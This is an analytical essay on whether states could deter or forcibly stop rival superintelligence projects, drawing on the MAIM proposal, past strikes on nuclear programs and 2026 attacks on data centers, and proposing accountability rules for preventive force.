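Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect threats to work between rivals even without a coalition. *Superintelligence Strategy*, their 2025 paper proposing "preventive sabotage", calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state close to superintelligence would hold back because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before they fell hopelessly behind, and its rivals would hold back for the same reason.

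"Superintelligence Strategy" describes how attacks on a rival's AI project could escalate. A state might begin by secretly sabotaging training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centers and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The paper recommends that states discuss beforehand what would provoke an attack, develop ways to check each other's projects and build data centers far from cities. Its main example of a project worth stopping is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves and each generation builds the next.

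The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a state would attack a project to prevent its completion rather than to retaliate. In their reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja write that MAIM therefore needs neither retaliation nor certainty about who carried out the sabotage. They are right that a developer can fear sabotage without knowing the saboteur, but assurance requires identifying the attacker, because the developer can't bargain with an unknown one.

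RAND researchers raised a simpler objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A developer loses its project whether it stops or is successfully sabotaged. In the inequality, C is then no larger than G, and the target has nothing to lose by continuing, even if sabotage is certain to succeed. In practice C will be somewhat larger, because a wrecked data center also costs money. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) concludes that a strong enough threat would probably have to include wider punishment, which is far more likely to lead to war. Its author had seen tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on more slowly.

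Hendrycks and Khoja answer that few states would race regardless of the consequences, and that threats would still be useful against one that did. Such a state would have to spend money protecting its project, might choose less dangerous methods, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. This is a reasonable case for making threats, but it is a weaker claim than saying that sabotage would deter the race.

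A government can't threaten effectively if it can't tell dangerous AI projects from harmless ones. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American analysts seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud computing service and mistaking this for a bid for superintelligence. They might also miss a real breakthrough in algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Missed projects lower p and false alarms raise q, which weakens both halves of the threat.

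Arnold adds that each side might strike early because it expected the other to. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM would reduce them by encouraging inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

The proposed limit is also hard to locate. AI already helps with AI research, and MIRI expects it to help a little more with each new model, so a developer might never take one step that clearly justified an attack. Developers can also make a model more capable after they have trained it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't require an exact limit. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, though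 nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja add that laws often use vague words such as "reasonable" and still restrain people.

The comparison works better for p than for q. A foreign government knows how to stay safe because it can easily avoid attacking the American power grid, but a laboratory that uses AI to write code and check experiments may not know how much of its research it must give up to be spared.

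The dispute over timing depends on how fast AI would improve once it was doing AI research itself. MIRI thinks this self-improvement might go too quickly for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say it would take months to years in most projections, and that inspections could support an earlier limit if it went faster. MIRI would also prefer an earlier limit, on chip factories or on the concentration of computing power, because outsiders can monitor these more easily. But an earlier limit would forbid more projects that are harmless, and countries would give up more by complying.

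Even a timely warning might not lead to an attack. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by RAND's Michael Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that America's 2018 nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to some cyberattacks. China might therefore choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. Karl Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, suggests that Beijing might not want to stop the Americans at all. It could let them reach AGI first, expecting to put the technology to better use soon afterwards. If so, the sabotage would not be mutual, and Washington would have little reason to hold back.

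Sabotage threats could still work despite these objections, which suggest that they would work best against a large, visible project, with a limit that both sides understood and inspections to confirm compliance. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will develop into such a system, which would be much closer to coalition enforcement than to the unilateral threats it began with.

### Would frightened leaders need a threat?

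A government that expects superintelligence to destroy it has no reason to build one. G is then below zero, and the inequality holds without any threat. Katzke and Futerman (2024) base their case for cooperation on this idea in *The Manhattan Trap*. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this, which makes a race look necessary. They argue that, under these same assumptions, a race would invite war, make loss of control more likely and give a few people at home enough power to overthrow democracy. Leaders who understood this would prefer that nobody raced.

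Each state would still race if it expected the other to. In a table of illustrative payoffs, both states get 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. So a state does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too. Verification therefore doesn't have to be close to perfect. Katzke and Futerman think people wrongly assume that a treaty would need strong enforcement, such as Yudkowsky's airstrikes. They suggest that the prospect of a war over superintelligence "may be enforcement enough."

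The result depends heavily on how much a leader values racing alone. If that value were 9 instead of 2, the required chance that the rival holds back would rise from one in nine to one in two. If it were 12, more than the 10 from mutual restraint, the leader would race even if certain that the rival would hold back.

Katzke and Futerman use an example to show how a cautious government could still decide to race. Suppose Washington sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as an uncontrolled one, it will build its own. Inspections that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 percent would reverse that choice without anyone having to threaten an attack.

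The argument is strong if leaders share the fear. Katzke and Futerman assume that they do, but at present they don't, as Trump's dismissal of the danger shows. The prospect of war also isn't really an alternative to enforcement, because it restrains a government only if that government thinks someone might attack. That makes it an unstated threat, with no published limit and no promise to spare those who comply.

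MIRI considers some actors too tempted by superintelligence for anyone to deter. It writes that its coalition, unlike NATO, would exist to defeat a threat rather than deter one. In a footnote, it acknowledges that states might merely fear that such actors exist.

For an actor of this kind, G is larger than any C the coalition could impose. This justifies keeping chips out of its hands, but not giving up on assurances. A company that wants to gamble usually has a government that can close it down, and that government may respond well to assurances. If the coalition wrongly decided that the government could not be deterred either, it would see no point in offering to spare the government, which would then have no reason to stop.

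### Keeping promises at home

Leaders also have to justify both threats and concessions to their own people. Wildeford and Delaney think an American president who slowed AI development because of a Chinese threat would look weak and open to blackmail, even if the bargain was good. They add that fear of war could instead push a president to accept a bad bargain. MIRI notes that a government may hesitate to restrain private companies if it thinks those companies are its best chance of winning.

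A leader may also be unable to deliver a promised reward. In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration tried to separate its demands about South Africa's nuclear program from the demand to end apartheid. Congress then passed broad sanctions over apartheid, so South Africa's government expected no relief from making nuclear concessions. Before the 2015 agreement with Iran, the Obama administration arranged the drafting of legislation to limit Congress's ability to interfere with lifting sanctions. This helped close the deal but didn't stop a later president from leaving it.

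States could do more to commit themselves in advance. Coalition members could agree that chip sales to a violator would stop automatically unless a majority voted to continue them. That would make a penalty more likely without requiring any member to volunteer to impose it, and it would make free-riding harder. Members could also publish the conditions for ending sanctions, as MIRI's draft does for attacks.

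Mazarr wants the United States and China to formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The promise would lower q, but it would also remove the threat. That makes sense for Mazarr, who expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and the threat to do more harm than good. A narrower promise could protect only declared data centers that admitted inspectors and kept to the agreed limits. Developers would then be safer inside the system than outside it. A leading state could make this promise alone.

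None of these commitments is unbreakable. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment can outweigh a government's fear for its survival. Strong commitments can also be dangerous when both sides make them. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative to accepting MAIM that they call risky, in which the United States would commit in advance to massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects. If China had publicly committed to attacking a project that crossed its limit, a false alarm could leave both governments choosing between breaking their word and starting a war.

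## Would force work, and could it start a wider war?

A government whose threat has failed must decide whether carrying it out would achieve anything. No government has openly attacked an AI project to stop it, so the best evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programs.

### Sixteen attacks on nuclear programs

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010) covers every known case since 1941 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. In its statistical tests, such cases were more likely when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when the country seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, and when the two states' foreign policy interests diverged. The prospect of retaliation did not deter attackers, and fear of international condemnation seemed to make no difference. Another team later reran the study's code and got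 the same estimate for violent conflict, which confirms the calculation but doesn't test whether the cases were well chosen.

Fear of condemnation has sometimes discouraged states from using force. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes how India decided against bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, partly because its officials expected the world to condemn them. President George W. Bush refused an Israeli request to bomb the Syrian reactor because he expected "severe blowback," and Israel then bombed it without the United States.

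In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear programs from 1942 to 2007. The peacetime attacks delayed the target's program, but only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective because attackers often missed or didn't know where the important sites were. In 1991 the United States bombed many Iraqi nuclear plants, but some survived because the Americans didn't know about them. The Allies had to attack a single heavy-water plant in occupied Norway several times. A commando raid failed in 1942, and the plant lost only a few months' production after a bombing in November 1943.

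The peacetime finding rests on very little evidence. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012) lists only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Israel's attacks on Iraq and Syria. Two cases can show that a strike can delay a nuclear program but not how likely a delay is, and scholars disagree about one of them.

### Iraq and Syria

Israel's 1981 attack on Osirak destroyed the reactor and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Governments condemned the attack at first, but according to the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, people soon came to see it as proof that force could stop a nuclear program without harmful consequences for the attacker. Dick Cheney, the American defense secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the Israeli pilots for making that war easier.

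Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and reached a less favorable conclusion. Iraq had no nuclear weapons program before the attack, and the attack led it to start one in secret. Losing the reactor forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route, and the new program was very inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

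Supporters of the attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor can answer that without it, Saddam Hussein might have had a bomb when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. That is possible, but the argument depends on Iraq using Osirak to make the bomb, and the reactor was poorly suited to that and under international inspection. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* summarizes Braut-Hegghammer's evidence that the Iraqi program was "basically drifting" before the attack. The attack led Iraq to replace the reactor with a program that inspectors didn't know about.

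The Syrian case is better evidence that force works. Israel destroyed the reactor, which North Korea was helping to build, before it started operating. Syria bulldozed the ruins, did not retaliate, and is not known to have built another. Fuhrmann and Kreps point out that Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their facilities in one place. Both also relied on foreign suppliers, who may back out after an attack, as France did in Iraq's case.

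In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the program is. A country that has barely started may decide that rebuilding is too expensive. A country that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster, has officials and scientists who want to, and has a new reason to want a deterrent. The brief offers this as a plausible hypothesis, and there are too few cases to test it properly.

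If the same holds for AI, an attack would work best against a small country with one large cluster of imported chips. China has many data centers, plenty of engineers and its own chip industry, so it would probably rebuild and hide more of its work. It would also need fewer chips over time if algorithms keep improving. At the rate Scher and colleagues estimate, about 10,000 chips could do the work of a destroyed cluster of 90,000 after two years, and they would be easier to hide.

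Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that the successful attacks came well before the nuclear threat was imminent, when an attack is hardest to justify legally. An early attack on an AI project would have the same problem, and the evidence against the project would be weaker.

### Iran after June 2025

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran's nuclear program was unlikely to work, because Iran had spread the program over several sites, might have secret ones, and had the experts to rebuild. They also thought an attack was less likely than the news coverage implied, because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. The two countries exchanged missiles and airstrikes in 2024, and Israel attacked the program in June 2025. Their forecast about the likelihood of an attack was wrong, but the order of events fits their finding that earlier conflict makes an attack more likely.

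American officials disagreed about the results within days. President Donald Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the sites. A leaked preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon's spokesman said in July that it was probably closer to two years. Estimates can differ because restarting some enrichment takes much less time than rebuilding the whole program. The administration also had an obvious reason to prefer the higher figure.

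More than a year after the 12-day campaign against Iran, nobody outside the country can tell whether it worked. The campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared that plant to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, on June 12, 2025, the day before Israel attacked. Inspectors have never seen it. They don't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

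They have also lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium. The agency estimated the stockpile at 440.9 kilograms as of June 13, 2025, but cannot establish how much there is now or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). By the agency's usual measure, the estimated amount would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

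Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, a largely symbolic step because China and Russia can veto sanctions, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In November the United States and three European governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, 2026).

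The attack did serious physical damage, but the outside world lost much of its knowledge of the program. An attack on an AI project could have the same drawback. If a coalition bombed one declared data center, the owner would probably expel the inspectors from all the others.

### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel began striking Iran again on February 28, 2026, eight months after the first attack. They evidently did not think the first attack had ended the danger, although they now had wider aims. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other senior officials (ABC News, *Iran live updates*, 2026).

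In June 2025 Iran had answered the American bombing with a missile attack, announced beforehand, on a US base in Qatar, and a ceasefire soon followed. This time it attacked Gulf states that host American bases and threatened shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil. The two governments signed a memorandum in June 2026 to end the war, but talks stalled and they continued to exchange strikes. By early December, the United States was blockading Iranian ports, and on December 6 Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said, "There is no trust." Over one weekend, British maritime authorities recorded six incidents involving tankers in the region and classified five as attacks.

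The most likely reason Iran responded more forcefully in 2026 than in 2025 is that the attackers killed its head of state, which gave its government good reason to think it was fighting for survival. In 2025 the United States had bombed three nuclear sites and stopped. Iran had also learned that holding back in 2025 did not protect it from a second attack. A country whose data center had been bombed might draw the same lesson and respond more forcefully from the start.

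The war has stayed regional. China and Russia warned in November against renewed military action, according to The Irish Times' *Iran says contacts with US over ending war continue* (2026), but neither has joined the fighting. They might behave differently if the target were one of them.

### Data centers under fire

In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities, two in the United Arab Emirates by direct hits and one in Bahrain by a strike nearby. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and that water used to fight the fires did further damage. It also reports that in April a disruption at a second group of facilities took Amazon's whole Bahrain region offline. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main hub there with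 cruise missiles (TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026)).

On September 15 Amazon acknowledged that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or in one of its three zones in the Emirates. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them.

These attacks are the best available evidence of what happens when a state bombs data centers, though Iran's purpose was retaliation and the facilities were running ordinary cloud services. They suggest that a data center is easy to damage and slow to repair, and they show that its work can continue elsewhere. A company training a frontier model would have more trouble moving than Amazon's customers did, because it would need tens of thousands of spare chips. But it could copy the partly trained model in advance and resume training once it found the chips.

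Future targets may be harder to hit. The Emirates are considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Braut-Hegghammer had warned that attacks on nuclear plants drive programs underground.

Iran is far weaker than the United States, yet it disabled several American data centers for months. A country whose AI project was attacked would not need an equally strong military to hit back at the attacker's AI industry.

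### When the target has nuclear weapons

Nearly all the nuclear programs that states have attacked belonged to countries without nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann mentions a few cases where the intended target already had them. Some American officials wanted to strike the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and Moscow considered attacking China's nuclear plants in 1969, but neither attack took place. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's nuclear complex at Dimona and missed by a long way.

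The finding that retaliation doesn't deter attackers comes almost entirely from cases in which the target could retaliate only with conventional weapons. It may not apply to the United States and China, which have the leading AI projects and also have nuclear weapons.

The historical record probably also overstates how well force would work against a major power, because governments tend to attack when they expect to succeed without too much risk. The United States did not attack China's nuclear program in 1964 or North Korea's in 1994, partly because officials thought an attack would be too dangerous. If it had attacked both, the average result might look considerably worse.

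Conventional strikes on a nuclear power do not always lead to nuclear war. In May 2025 India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, attacked each other with missiles and drones for four days and then stopped. But neither was trying to deprive the other of a technology it considered essential to its future.

### Who would fight back, and who would stay out?

If the United States alone bombed a data center in China, Beijing could retaliate against American forces in Asia, American data centers or Taiwan. Allies that host American bases might try to stay neutral by forbidding their use, but that would help only if China believed them. The Emirates and Bahrain, which host American bases, came under attack in a war that the United States and Israel had started.

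A coalition would make escalation less likely if it included the countries that would otherwise help the target. The Joint Chiefs made this point about Soviet cooperation in 1963. If China and the United States acted together against a data center in a third country, that country would have no great power to turn to. But if the United States and its allies acted against China, each extra member would give China another place to retaliate and might commit another government to the war.

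The table gives rough judgments for four cases.

| Attack | Who might retaliate | Who might stay out | Would the target see it as limited? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States alone, against China | China, with nuclear weapons in reserve | Some American allies, if China lets them | Probably not |
| United States alone, against a small state | The target, mostly against nearby bases and shipping | Most great powers | Perhaps, if its leaders are safe |
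| United States and its allies, against China | China, against several members | Few countries in the region | Very unlikely |
| United States and China, against a small state | The target, with little outside help | Nearly everyone | More likely, if they published the rule first |

One attack on record resembles enforcement. In January 1993 the United States fired cruise missiles at an Iraqi uranium enrichment plant because Iraq was not fully complying with UN-ordered inspections. Fuhrmann reports that the attack significantly curtailed one of Iraq's enrichment methods. It did not start a wider war, but Iraq had lost a war two years earlier and no great power was willing to fight for it. The same attack on a strong country might have led to a wider war.

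The target's commanders would judge whether a strike was limited partly by what they could observe in the first hour. To bomb a data center deep inside China, American aircraft might first have to destroy radars and air defense missiles. Chinese officers could not tell whether the aircraft planned to attack the data center, the country's leaders or its nuclear forces. Any accident would add to the confusion. On December 4, 2026, an American F-16 went down over the Strait of Hormuz, and the US military's preliminary finding was that another American aircraft had targeted it by mistake.

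Publishing a rule for the use of force beforehand would make it easier to believe that a strike had a limited aim, and a coalition is better placed than a single state to provide such a rule. But an effective strike is hard to present as limited, whoever carries it out. China could absorb a delay of a few months to its AI program. If a strike instead ended China's chance of keeping up with the United States, Chinese leaders would face the kind of lasting shift in power that gives a state a reason to fight immediately. A coalition could avoid this only if its other members stopped their own projects too, so that China lost a data center but remained a great power.

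### How much risk of war would cancel the gain?

Suppose an AI project carries a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, and a strike has a 60 percent chance of ending that danger. The strike would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points (60 percent of 5). If a great-power war would be as bad as the catastrophe, the strike does more harm than good once it raises the chance of war by more than 3 percentage points.

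The two outcomes are unlikely to be equally bad. The general rule is

break-even added risk of war = 3% × (harm of the catastrophe ÷ harm of the war)

The table measures harm by the number of people who would die. The figures for the wars are assumptions.

| Deaths in the AI catastrophe | Deaths in the war | Break-even added risk of war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million | 400 million | 0.75% |
| 8 billion (extinction) | 2 billion | 12% |
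| 8 billion (extinction) | 400 million | 60% |
| 8 billion (extinction) | 100 million | None, since even a certain war would kill fewer people than the strike saves on average |

Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. Someone who counts that loss could judge extinction to be thousands of times worse than a war with survivors. The rule would then favor the strike even if it was certain to start the war.

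But a great-power war could itself lead to extinction, either directly or by pushing frightened governments to build superintelligence in a hurry, with fewer safety tests. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that such a war ends in extinction. Then even someone who cares only about extinction should reject the strike if it raises the chance of war by more than 30 percentage points, because it would add more than the 3 points of extinction risk it was supposed to remove. Giving extinction more weight doesn't change that result, since the strike both adds and removes extinction risk.

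All the inputs are open to dispute. The 5 percent should include only the danger that stopping this project would remove, so it falls if another developer is close behind. People who study AI also disagree about this figure by far more than a factor of ten.

The 60 percent is the chance of ending the danger, not just of destroying the building. Israel destroyed the reactor at Osirak, and Iraq responded by starting a weapons program. Suppose that in the other 40 percent of cases the developer carries on in secret and more hastily, doubling the risk from 5 to 10 percent. The overall risk after a strike is then 4 percent (40 percent of 10), so the strike removes one percentage point instead of three, and every break-even figure falls to a third of its earlier value. If the strike failed half the time, it would remove no risk.

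The added risk of war from a strike is probably the hardest number to estimate, because no state has bombed a nuclear-armed rival's most valued technology project. An official thinking of India and Pakistan might put it at 2 percent, while one picturing American bombers crossing half of China might put it at 30 percent. If the strike removes one percentage point of extinction risk and a war has a 10 percent chance of ending in extinction, the strike reduces overall extinction risk only if it adds less than 10 percentage points to the risk of war. The first official would therefore favor the strike, and the second would oppose it.

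## How could those who use force be held to account?

The official who estimated a 2 percent risk of war might order the strike and be wrong about that risk or about the AI project. Today that official's government would probably face little penalty for the mistake. The Security Council decided in 1981 that Iraq was entitled to redress for Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor, but Israel never paid any. A government that expects no penalty for a false alarm has less reason to check its evidence.

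Soon after the invasion of Iraq, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane argued in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004) that a state may use force against a danger that is not yet imminent, but only within institutions that hold it accountable for the decision.

### Four views that Buchanan and Keohane reject

Buchanan and Keohane start from the basic rights of everyone a war could affect, including people in the target country, though they let a government give its own citizens some priority.

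Some just war theorists forbid all preventive war. Buchanan and Keohane think this goes too far, because a state can wrongly expose others to terrible danger long before it attacks. They draw on criminal law, which punishes conspiracy even when the planned crime has not been carried out. They also reject the view that leaders may use force whenever it serves the national interest, because it ignores everyone else's rights. George W. Bush's 2002 National Security Strategy stretched self-defense to cover threats that had not fully formed, which would let each state decide for itself whether its use of force was justified.

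The fourth view is existing law, which most experts think requires Security Council approval for preventive force. The political scientist Benjamin Banta writes in *Grasping neither war nor peace* (2018) that Buchanan and Keohane find this rule both too strict and too lax. One permanent member can veto a justified action for bad reasons, and hardly anyone is held to account if the council approves an unjustified one.

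### How the proposal would work

A state that wanted to use preventive force would first sign a contract with a diverse group of other states. It would then present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to let an impartial body review the action afterwards. That body would check whether the state's earlier statements were accurate and whether the force was proportionate.

If the report were unfavorable, the attacker might have to pay compensation. If it had occupied the country, it would still have to feed and protect the population but would lose much of its power to make decisions there. A strong state might promise to pay and then refuse, so Buchanan and Keohane suggest that it deposit assets beforehand. The 1981 agreements that ended the Iran hostage crisis used this method.

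States that opposed the action would also face review. If the danger was real and the action proportionate, they might have to help pay for reconstruction or help keep the peace. Buchanan and Keohane compare these states to conscientious objectors, who may refuse to fight but accept burdens of similar weight.

If the Security Council blocked the action, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies, which would conduct its own reviews before and after any use of force.

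All this goes much further than the UN Charter's duty to report self-defense, under which the attacker reports on itself and faces no penalty if the report is unfavorable.

Buchanan expects powerful states to accept such rules because they need credibility and allies. The funding of the two wars against Iraq provides some evidence for this. Other countries paid about 80 percent of the cost of the 1991 war, which the Security Council had approved. When Buchanan and Keohane wrote, the United States was paying more than 80 percent of the cost of the 2003 war, which the council had not approved. But the 1991 war also followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, which gave other countries a better reason to contribute.

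The proposal suits AI better than the law of self-defense does. In later work that Banta quotes, Buchanan justifies preventive force against those "wrongfully imposing a dire risk," which a reckless laboratory could do without meaning to attack anyone.

### Too much power for democracies?

Critics objected that the coalition of democracies would give some states special rights to govern others. Buchanan and Keohane later came to share much of this concern. In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, they warn that democracies might pursue their own interests under a humanitarian pretext, and that elected leaders answer to their own citizens and not to foreigners. They also expect China and Russia to treat such a coalition as a hostile alliance. One of the two scholars attended discussions of a similar plan in Shanghai and Beijing, where the Chinese participants made clear it was entirely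 unacceptable to them.

That plan would also have barred its members from using force against one another. Applied to AI, it would exempt the United States, which has the most advanced projects.

A coalition that authorized a strike on China would also bypass a safeguard, the Security Council veto. Buchanan and Keohane cite the political scientist Inis Claude, who compared the veto to a fuse in an electrical circuit. Claude thought it safer for the council to be unable to act when great powers were in sharp conflict.

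Buchanan and Keohane came to prefer agreements in which a democratic government consents in advance to intervention by states it has chosen, for example if a coup overthrows it. Nine of the Security Council's fifteen members could cancel such an agreement, and no member could veto the cancellation. A government could use a similar agreement to name the countries it would trust to disable a data center on its territory if a company there defied its regulators. But this would not restrain a government that was running the dangerous project itself, because Buchanan and Keohane would let a legitimate government withdraw its consent at any time.

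### Would it lead to more wars?

The philosopher David Luban argues that any general rule allowing states to attack distant threats would license too many wars. Buchanan replies that this risk calls for great caution but doesn't conclusively rule out preventive force. He also thinks the prospect of a burdensome review would discourage careless attacks. Neither can prove his case, because nobody has built the institutions that would conduct such reviews.

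Michael Doyle, who proposed a similar scheme in 2008, would weigh four things: how many people the threat could kill, how likely it is, how legitimate the response would be, and how far both sides have respected the law. A high score on one can make up for a low score on another, which is risky when the feared outcome is extinction. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 8 billion people means 8 million expected deaths, while a 50 percent chance of an attack that would kill a million means 500,000. A government could use such figures to justify bombing on very slight suspicion unless the threat also had to meet a minimum likelihood.

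Other critics doubt that the penalties would restrain great powers without something close to a world government to impose them. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States owed Nicaragua reparations for supporting armed rebels and mining its harbors. The United States rejected the judgment, vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance, and never paid. A deposit made in advance would partly solve this problem, but a government determined to attack could refuse to pay it.

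Banta's own objection concerns what happens after the fighting. Banta imagines the 2003 Iraq war fought under rules like these and concludes that they would not have reduced the harm to Iraqis enough. The objection is weaker for a strike on one data center, which needs no occupation or change of government, but it still applies if the target retaliates and the conflict grows.

### Five questions before a strike

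UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan was also worried about states acting alone. In *When is it right to fight?*, former Australian foreign minister Gareth Evans recalls that Annan warned the General Assembly in September 2003 of a "fundamental challenge" to the principles behind world peace. Annan then appointed a panel of senior figures, including Evans. In its December 2004 report, the United Nations' *A more secure world*, the panel advised states with a good case for preventive force to take it to the Security Council, and set out five criteria for the council to apply.

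An invented case shows how the criteria would work. Brazil has not joined MIRI's proposed treaty. American intelligence finds 10,000 H100-equivalents running at full power in an unannounced data center near Recife, and one informant reports that the operators are training a model above the treaty's limit. Without asking Brazil for an explanation, the United States destroys the building with cruise missiles, killing 12 night-shift workers. Inspectors later find that the chips were producing weather forecasts and had not trained any models.

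| Criterion | What the council would ask | The Recife strike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seriousness of threat | Is the harm clear and grave enough to justify force? | Grave if real, but the evidence was thin |
| Proper purpose | Is the main aim to avert that harm? | Probably, since Brazil is not a leading rival in AI |
| Last resort | Is there good reason to think peaceful measures would fail? | No, because Washington had not tried any |
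| Proportional means | Is this the least force that would work? | No, because cutting the power lines would have stopped the chips |
| Balance of consequences | Is force likely to work, and to do no more harm than inaction? | Disputed, because it depends on the odds of catastrophe |

The strike fails the tests of last resort and proportional means whatever the inspectors find. Even if a forbidden training run had proved Washington right about the danger, bombing before asking would still have been wrong. Reviewers can therefore judge much of a government's conduct without settling how dangerous AI is.

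But the panel wrote the criteria to guide a decision before force is used. It attached no penalties to them, and governments left them out of the declaration they adopted at the 2005 World Summit.

### Who would investigate the Recife strike?

Under Article XII of MIRI's draft treaty, the Executive Council would review the attack and decide whether it was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. Brazil could not file a complaint under Article XI because it is not a member. Article XII gives the Council no right to enter the ruins or read the American intelligence.

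Reviewers would need both the ruins and the intelligence. The ruins could show what the chips had been doing, but only the intelligence could show whether Washington had good reason to be alarmed. Buchanan and Keohane want the intervening states to guarantee reviewers free access to the country. But after an airstrike the attacker controls nothing on the ground, so the reviewers could enter only if Brazil let them. Brazil would probably do so if it were innocent, but if it were guilty it could use the first few days to remove evidence.

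Washington could also change its account of what it had known. To prevent this, a treaty could require an attacker to leave a sealed copy of its evidence with a neutral custodian before the strike. If that was too risky, the attacker could instead publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match the file if anyone altered it. A few reviewers with security clearances could later read the file without exposing the informant.

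The United States would also sit on the council reviewing its own strike, where it could veto a finding against itself.

Buchanan and Keohane faced the same problem with the UN Security Council. Adapting an idea from the law professor Thomas Franck, they suggest that the council agree before any attack to treat votes on the reviewers, their report and the penalties as procedural. Procedural votes need nine of fifteen members and cannot be vetoed. If the council waited until after an attack, a permanent member could try to veto the decision to call these votes procedural. It is more likely to accept the rule while it still wants the council's approval.

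The members of MIRI's council could likewise approve a list of reviewers every year. After an attack, they could choose five at random, leaving out anyone from the attacker, the target or their close allies. Members could comment on the reviewers' report but not block it.

### Who should pay?

The draft lets the council impose the same penalties for misuse of force as for forbidden training, but it does not mention compensation for the victim. Brazil would have lost the people, the building, and more than $300 million worth of chips at 2025 prices.

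States have sometimes paid compensation for mistaken strikes. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Washington blamed faulty targeting information, an explanation Beijing never accepted, and paid $28 million for the damage and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. A year earlier, American cruise missiles had destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan that Washington suspected of making an ingredient for nerve gas. Many experts came to doubt the evidence, but the United States opposed Sudan's request for a UN investigation and paid nothing. These two cases suggest that weak countries need rules on compensation more than strong countries do.

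A penalty could also correct some of a leading power's bias. In the earlier example, a government that gained 20 units from its rival's setback would attack at half the risk a neutral judge would require. Suppose it also lost about 33 units whenever it attacked a harmless project. If the chance of disaster were 40 percent, the chance that the project was harmless would be 60 percent, so the expected penalty would be about 20 units. That would cancel the government's gain and raise its threshold to the neutral judge's 40 percent.

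This works only if reviewers can recognize a harmless project and the government pays. Money may also be a poor deterrent when leadership in AI is at stake. If the United States had to replace Brazil's chips from its own stock and give the same number to other members, it would lose some of the computing power behind its lead.

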